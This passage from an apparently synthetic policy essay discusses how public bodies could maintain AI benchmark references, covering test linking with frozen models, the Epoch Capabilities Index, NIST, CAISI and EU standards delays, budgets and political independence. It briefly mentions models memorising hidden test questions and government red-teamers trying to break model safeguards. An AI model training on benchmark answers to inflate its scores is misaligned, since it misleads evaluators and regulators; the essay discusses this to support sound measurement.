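The public body should therefore choose models that finished training before anyone wrote the old test, or keep that test secret. It should also use several models, because a single one links the two tests imprecisely. With 500 questions in each test, the difficulty of 2.0 in the example has a margin of error of about 0.3. If the frozen model were weaker, with an ability of −2, it would get only about nine of the new questions right, and the margin would grow to 0.7.

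Linking the two tests therefore requires models that get some questions right and some wrong on each. When models improve quickly, there may be none that do. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, and its successor GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run. With results of only 0 and 100 per cent, nobody can calculate how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. Counting partial progress might still link the tests. On The Last Ones, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, and Mythos Preview completed 22. The public body should also start work on the new test before the old one is saturated, just as the WHO starts work on a replacement standard before its ampoules run out.

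The frozen models have to run under the same rules on both tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows how hard this is even within one version of a benchmark. In November 2025 Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens per problem, because they were increasingly running out, and reran only a selection of recent, high-performing models. In January 2026 it corrected the wording of one problem and reran every model that had scored above 10 per cent on the tier. Rerunning only some models was sensible for a research group, but a weak model from 2025 may still have a score from the old settings, and part of the gap between that score and a new model's could come from the token limit.

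Frozen models protect only the conversion between the two scales, so a model that has memorised answers to the new test will still score too high.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the largest working example of linking. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind it and uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks, so two models can be compared even if they have no benchmark in common.

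Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A computer estimates all three together from the scores. If every slope were the same, this would be the Rasch model applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

The slope determines how wide a range of models a benchmark can distinguish. ARC-AGI, an older set of puzzles from the makers of ARC-AGI-3, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, have the same estimated difficulty. But a model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20 to 80 per cent on ARC-AGI, and about 35 more on WeirdML. Ho and colleagues' estimate of progress works out at roughly 13 to 16 index points a year. At that rate, the best models would go from 20 to 80 per cent in about a year on ARC-AGI and in two or three years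 on WeirdML.

Test designers can therefore make a test last longer by accepting less precision. The blog post *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that 1,000 questions of similar difficulty distinguish well between models near that level but poorly between much weaker or stronger ones. If the questions vary widely in difficulty, the test covers more models but measures each less precisely. A public body that expects to replace its test slowly should probably choose the wider spread and pay for more questions.

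The index also needs fixed points, as the Celsius scale used the freezing and boiling points of water. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two values have no uncertainty by definition, like the value assigned to a new WHO standard, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. A model enters the index only if at least four of its scores are between 10 and 90 per cent. Scores near 0 or 100 per cent provide little information about capability, and the same problem arises when a frozen model takes a test that is far too easy or too hard for it.

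Some evidence suggests that the combined scale measures more than its individual benchmarks do. Ho and colleagues compared it with METR's time horizons, which estimate the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a person would need. The combined scale explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of those horizons. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62 per cent.

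The method simplifies by assuming that one number can describe a model. For example, Lee found that GPT-6 Astra scored six points higher in mathematics than in software engineering. Ho and colleagues cite their colleague Greg Burnham, who found a second pattern in addition to the general one. He called this combination of strong coding with weak vision and maths "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues argue that the single number still predicts most scores well, and suggest trying versions with several dimensions.

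The index also depends on how the benchmarks are divided up. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice, even though no model had answered a new question. Ho and colleagues suspect that the method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because so few models have done well on them.

A more basic criticism, made in the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, is that the S-shaped curve itself determines how large each step in capability is. With a slope of 1, a rise from 50 to 73 per cent counts the same as one from 88 to 95. Another curve could fit the data about as well and make those steps unequal. According to the essay, though, this would mostly affect fine detail, since the index has a correlation of about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models.

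A more serious problem, according to the essay, is that people design benchmarks around the models of the day. If AI progress slowed while designers wrote tests that covered narrower ranges of ability, scores would still rise from low to high on one test after another, and progress might look steady. The formula can separate slower progress from narrower tests only by assuming that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from its difficulty and slope.

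This criticism matters most for claims about the speed of progress. Ho and colleagues' method for detecting acceleration raised a false alarm 38 per cent of the time, on average, in simulations with no acceleration. They advise using it only alongside other evidence. A licensing office would more often need to know whether a new model is at least as capable as a particular older one, which depends more on the order of the models than on the exact distance between them.

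An index of this kind would still need changes before a public body could certify it. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that a model's score may shift slightly when Epoch AI adds results for other models, and that the two fixed points may be revisited. A drop from 151 to 150 is tolerable in research, but it would put a developer whose licence required 151 below the threshold. A public body could publish dated editions and state which edition each certificate uses. It would also have to choose the benchmarks in advance so nobody could raise a score by adding a favourable one.

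### When the scale breaks

Linking scores on an old test to scores on its replacement always produces a number, even when the two tests measure different abilities. After models saturated FrontierMath Tier 4, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) introduced 68 harder problems, associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, that nobody had solved as of August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3 per cent, and the other four models tested scored zero.

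The Rasch formula would make the new problems 7.2 units harder than Tier 4, since GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on Tier 4 and 3 per cent on the new problems. But a Tier 4 problem has a known answer and the model only has to submit the right value, while an Erdős problem requires a complete formal proof of something that nobody may know how to prove. A model could be good at finding answers and poor at writing Lean, so the 7.2 would combine the difficulty of solving the problems with the difficulty of writing formal proofs. With four scores of zero, there is no way to check whether other models would give a similar figure.

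Zero Energy may have the same problem. The Last Ones contains weaknesses that its designers planted, while success on Zero Energy required models to find routes that nobody had planted. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. This looks more like a new ability than an improvement in the old one.

A public body can test for a break by linking the old and new tests through several frozen models with different strengths. Suppose two of these models each score 50 per cent on an old maths test of 500 questions. On a new test of the same length, the one that is good at coding scores 27 per cent and the other scores 12 per cent. The first score implies a difficulty of 1 for the new test and the second implies 2, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Averaging them to 1.5 would produce a conversion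 that was wrong for both kinds of model.

In that case the public body should start a new scale and print on the certificate that scores on the old test can't be converted to it. It could still run both tests for a year and report both scores, which would give buyers time to learn what the new number means. Old certificates would remain accurate about the old test, but any law that set a limit on the old scale would need a new limit.

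## Whether public bodies can maintain the references

When a test saturates, someone has to write a new one, run frozen models on both and explain the new scores to everyone who relied on the old ones. Chemists also replace their references, but the substances they measure, such as cholesterol, don't change. A public body that maintained references for AI would need enough money and staff to repeat this work well every year or two. Developers and buyers would also have to believe that it was free from outside pressure.

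### How long official documents take

NIST usually publishes a draft, takes comments for two or three months and then revises it. *Guidelines* (2024) contains the second draft of AI 800-1, its advice on preventing the misuse of powerful models. NIST also asked for comments on an outline for an AI testing standard, and in a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) still listed releasing the full text as the next step. The newest draft, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is about measuring uplift, the help a model gives someone beyond what they already know.

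| Document | Draft or outline | Comments due | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1, misuse risk | July 2024, revised January 2025 | March 2025 | Second draft |
| Standard on AI testing | Outline in 2025 | September 2025 | Full text awaited in March 2026 |
| AI 800-2, benchmark tests | January 2026 | March 2026 | Still cited as a draft in July |
| AI 200-2, custom evaluations | August 2026 | October 2026 | Draft |
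| SP 2400-801, uplift | November 2026 | February 2027 | Open for comment |

The comment periods account for little of the delay. AI 800-1 went through two drafts in six months, but no final version seems to have followed. The testing standard has more steps left, because NIST plans to submit its text to the bodies that write international standards, and ISO commonly allows up to three years for a new standard.

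None of these documents supplies test questions. NAAIMES (2026), the guide that the international network of government AI bodies issued in July, expressly leaves out how evaluators should build their own tests.

CAISI has produced one benchmark with a contractor, Scale AI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the two announced their agreement in February 2025, and Scale unveiled the benchmark, DualChem, 20 months later. It has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm.

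At the pace that Ho and colleagues estimated for the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best models would gain 22 to 27 points in twenty months, enough for a narrow test to go from hard to saturated. Designers who start that early must write questions for models much better than any they can try them on. DualChem avoided this problem. When Scale ran about 30 leading models on it, they generally got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67 per cent.

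A public body could work faster if it consulted only on its procedure, not on the questions. NIST's cryptography server creates new inputs for every test without consulting anyone, because public rules already define a fair input. An AI institute could spend a year agreeing how to choose, check and score questions, then replace the questions every few months under the same rules. NIST has at least planned one quick project. In early 2026 it set out to form a working group on detecting faked images and recordings, and scheduled a first kit with data, tools and a benchmark for September.

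### The European standards

The EU's AI Act shows the risk of making a law depend on technical standards that do not exist yet. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write standards to support the Act by the end of April 2025. They missed the deadline. No draft went to public enquiry until October 2025, when the one on quality management did. The two bodies then adopted a shortened procedure, hoping to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. In fairness to them, the Commission made its request before the Act's wording was final.

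The Act's main duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were originally to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, partly because the standards were late, the Commission proposed postponing these duties until standards or other support were ready. The latest start dates would be December 2027 for most of these systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

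A developer that follows a standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. Without one, the developer has to devise its own evidence, which a regulator may reject. Makers of certain biometric systems may assess their own products if they apply the official standards in full, but they must go to an outside body if no standards exist. The Commission can fill a gap with its own "common specifications", but it would then have to solve the technical problems that held up the standards.

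Article 15(2) of the Act comes close to calling for public reference standards. It requires the Commission to encourage, as appropriate, the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, in cooperation with organisations such as metrology and benchmarking authorities. But it sets no deadline or budget, and it doesn't require the Commission to issue a benchmark or anyone to use one. The Commission also proposed postponing the part of the Act that contains Article 15, although it is free to start this work early.

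The related work so far is useful but scattered. The critical review of benchmarks by Eriksson and colleagues came from the Commission's Joint Research Centre. European metrology institutes have made simulated heart traces for testing medical AI. Since 2023 the EU has also co-funded facilities where companies can test AI products for farming, health care, manufacturing and cities. The Commission does not appear to have issued or endorsed a common reference benchmark under Article 15(2).

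### Writing a test into law

A legislator who wants certainty will be tempted to write a specific test and pass mark into law, such as 80 per cent on version 2.1. Version 2.1 then remains the legal test even after models have saturated it or been trained on its answers. When a US federal agency incorporates an outside document into a regulation, it adopts only the edition it names and must amend the regulation to use a later one. Europe's old driving cycle was part of EU legislation and stayed in use until 2017, long after its results had diverged from emissions on the road.

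Alternatively, the law can name a procedure and the body that maintains it. Virginia's rule on police use of face recognition refers to NIST's testing programme rather than a particular set of photographs, so NIST can add new photographs without asking the state legislature. The AI Act takes a similar approach to general-purpose models. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, but lets the Commission change that threshold and add benchmarks as technology changes.

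The maintaining body could take a product off the market by making the test harder, so the law would need to limit how the body may change the test. It could require the body to publish how scores on each new edition convert to the old scale. If the scores can't be converted reliably, the regulator should decide the new limit.

Keeping test questions secret can conflict with people's right to know what the law requires of them. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest justified access to certain European standards because they form part of EU law. A public body could probably respect that principle if it published its rules, scoring method and sample questions and kept only the live questions secret, as driving examiners do with the test route.

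### Money and staff

CAISI is a very small organisation for the work the US government has given it.

| Budget | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal year 2026 | Up to $10 million |
| CAISI, White House request for 2027 | $28 million |
| CAISI, House bill for 2027 to 2032 | $20 million |
| CAISI, amendment to the House bill, withdrawn | $100 million |
| UK AISI | About £66 million |
| NIST's laboratories, fiscal year 2026 | $843.9 million |

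*Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the bill, called its $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The $20 million would only be an authorisation, which permits Congress to spend the money later. Federal Budget IQ quotes lawmakers' instructions to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement across NIST in 2026, including up to $10 million through CAISI.

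*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts CAISI's current budget slightly higher, at $11 million, and reports a White House request to raise it to $28 million. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory funding by 14 per cent, to $729.2 million. NIST says it would protect its measurement services from the cuts. Still, an AI reference programme would depend on the laboratories' statisticians and experience with certificates.

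If an expert question costs about $1,000 to write and check, a published set of 600 questions and a matching private set would together cost about $1.2 million. Replacing ten such pairs every 18 months would cost about $8 million a year, not counting the cost of running models. That would be most of CAISI's present $10 million budget but less than a third of the $28 million.

CAISI has many other jobs. In the March presentation, NIST lists tests of American models for cyber, chemical and biological risks, quick evaluations of new Chinese models, research on attacks against AI agents, and guidance for developers. CAISI also chairs a government taskforce on testing AI for national security. A reference programme would compete with all of this, and routine upkeep tends to get lower priority than work such as evaluating a newly released Chinese model.

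Salaries are a further constraint. Ordinary US civil-service pay stops a little below $200,000, and leading AI companies often pay experienced researchers several times that. The House bill would let CAISI hire "critical technical experts" but caps their number. Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove the cap but withdrew that one too. Britain's AISI has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000, which is high for the civil service there, and says it has more than 100 technical staff. The UK's National Physical Laboratory employs roughly a thousand people, but AI is a small part of its work.

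### What government can add

Some of the money might be wasted if government is the wrong body to write the tests. NIST's face recognition tests succeeded because the government owned millions of photographs that developers had never seen. The government has no comparable store of text or code. Developers have already collected much of the public web, and a company like Scale can hire chemists by the hour. An official test of programming or mathematics might therefore be no better than a private one and arrive later.

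This is probably right for programming and mathematics, but the case is different for dangerous abilities. CAISI's taskforce includes the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Energy, whose staff know which steps in building a weapon are hard and which a chemistry student could manage. A contractor may not know this, or may not be allowed to write it down. Government also has better access to models. CAISI has agreements with three leading developers that let it test models before release and that waive the terms of service, so its staff can try to break the safeguards.

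Private evaluators could benefit from a classified test even though they could not use it. CAISI could run 20 models on both a classified set of weapons questions and a public set of harmless ones, then announce only whether models that scored higher on one set also tended to score higher on the other. Only the government could make this comparison, which is equivalent to the commutability check that chemists make with fresh blood.

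Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, described the partnership to FedScoop in much the same terms, saying that Scale knew how to build tests, while the government understood the risks and could bring people together. The government also chose chemistry.

Neutrality is the other traditional advantage of a public body. OpenAI and Google would presumably be as wary of a test from Anthropic as makers of infant formula are of a rival's reference material. But a government can also favour some companies over others.

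### Closer to the White House

The US centre began as the AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and that autumn CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The House bill would rename it again. These changes don't affect measurements, but they make the documents harder to follow. For example, NIST's latest draft is about "SI-driven uplift", where SI means super intelligence, but metrology institutes have long used SI to mean the International System of Units.

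The changes in who runs the centre matter more. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News in November 2026, cited two unnamed former officials who said that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in. One director had been fired in April after only days in the job, and his successor resigned after a few months.

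Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report in The Information that three senior agency officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some people told the Associated Press that the move could bring the agency more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics feared that the White House could alter or mute the agency's findings to suit the industry.

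That fear is about the future, but the centre has already become less open. By August it had stopped publishing its reports on how particular models performed, and Congress was asking why. It still publishes guidance, but losing the reports is more serious for a reference programme, because private evaluators cannot use a certified value that nobody publishes.

CAISI's mission would raise doubts about its impartiality even if the White House did not interfere. Gates and Szakal list "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors" among the aims of its larger budget. In its AI plan, the administration also tells NIST to examine whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. A government may have good reasons to study this, but a Chinese developer, or a European buyer comparing American and Chinese models, could reasonably want a second opinion. Britain's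 AISI is not independent of ministers either. It is part of a government department, which changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name in 2025.

### How metrology institutes have kept their distance

NIST has survived political pressure before. In 1953, when it was called the National Bureau of Standards, its tests showed that the battery additive AD-X2 did not work. The maker complained, and the Commerce Secretary forced the bureau's director, Allen Astin, to resign. Scientists protested, and many threatened to leave. The secretary reinstated Astin, and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences later supported the bureau's findings. Astin had little legal protection. He got his job back because other chemists could repeat the tests and scientists outside the government were willing to protest.

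Metrology institutes now have a more regular safeguard. Under an arrangement they signed in 1999, they measure the same samples and publish how far each result lies from an agreed reference value. If a minister ordered one institute to report a flattering figure, that figure would stand out from the others.

The international network of AI institutes could copy this with fairly little extra work. Its members already run joint tests, though they have not always published each institute's scores. If they published each institute's results on a named open-weight model for every exercise, political interference with the measurements would be easier to spot. Publishing these results would not reveal interference in what an institute chose to test or whether it released a report.

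Low stakes have probably also protected metrologists from political pressure. Few politicians care what cholesterol level is certified for a serum sample, but a certified AI evaluation score might decide whether a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can release its product.

### A threshold that nobody outside can check

In August 2026 the White House completed a testing framework that President Trump had ordered on 2 June. It has almost none of these safeguards. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it covers the ability of advanced models to carry out cyberattacks and that developers take part voluntarily. According to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026), the White House did not disclose the document, its metrics or the date when companies would start using it. *White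 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) later found that the framework was still not public.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how the order works. Officials build a classified benchmark, and a model that reaches a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer to let it examine the model for up to 30 days before the first trusted partners receive it. The director of the NSA both sets the standard and makes the final decision on whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake.

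A private evaluator can't calibrate its own test against a result it will never see, though there are good reasons to hide the questions in a hacking test, and perhaps to hide the threshold from attackers. The framework would also exempt open models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Evaluators could have used those models as references.

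The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors of the standard. The centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they take no money from the developers. The agencies they would be checking fund them, which is a weakness, but they would still be better than no check.

### Other possible maintainers

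Singapore has given this work to the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit owned by the state's media and technology regulator, with large technology companies among its members. The foundation publishes free testing software and a set of checks that companies can run themselves. These are closer to a written procedure than to a certified value, because evaluators can all follow the same steps but the foundation does not certify a score for them to reproduce. Singapore has no leading AI developer of its own, so it has less reason to favour one, and it could probably add a frozen reference model to the software at little cost.

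MLCommons, an industry consortium, already maintains something like a reference benchmark. Its AILuminate test, released in December 2024, uses about 24,000 prompts in 12 categories of hazard, from violent crime to bad medical advice. Developers can practise on roughly half of them, and MLCommons keeps the rest hidden for official tests. Every developer already knows that the right answer is to respond safely, but hiding the prompts prevents a model from learning to do so only for those wordings.

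AILuminate grades models from "poor" to "excellent", mostly by comparing their rate of unsafe answers with that of a reference system built from openly available models. It is perhaps the nearest thing in use to the frozen reference model, although it grades the model being tested and does not check the evaluator. The main objection to AILuminate is that it is controlled by MLCommons, whose members include Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which have an interest in a test their products can pass.

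Non-profit evaluators such as METR and Epoch AI are usually faster and more open than governments or consortia. Few official bodies would have repaired a faulty test as openly as Epoch AI repaired FrontierMath, but OpenAI paid for that test. Non-profits also depend on donors for money and on developers for access. They can't promise that a reference will still exist in ten years, which a hospital or a court might need.

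The most promising arrangement may be the one used for the cholesterol serum, which a private company prepared and NIST certified. For AI, contractors would write the questions, and the public body would set the rules, check the answers, run the frozen models and publish the value. The public body would need statisticians and a few subject experts, but not a large staff of question writers.

DualChem is a first attempt at this division of labour. Fenkell stresses that the questions are held back so that models have never seen them. Yet Scale also sells training data to AI developers, and Meta bought 49 per cent of the company in 2025. There is no sign that any questions have leaked, but a licensing test should not rely on one contractor that sells to AI developers and is partly owned by one.

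Several contractors could act as a check on one another. Suppose three firms each write 400 questions on the same subject, and the public body draws 200 from each at random for a hidden test. If a model with a true accuracy of 60 per cent has learned all of one firm's questions, it will score 100 per cent on those and about 60 per cent on the others, a gap far too large to be due to chance. If it had learned only a third of that firm's questions, it would still score about 73 per cent on them, and the 13-point gap would exceed the margin of error of roughly 8 points. The public body would know which firm to question and could drop that firm's items from the score.
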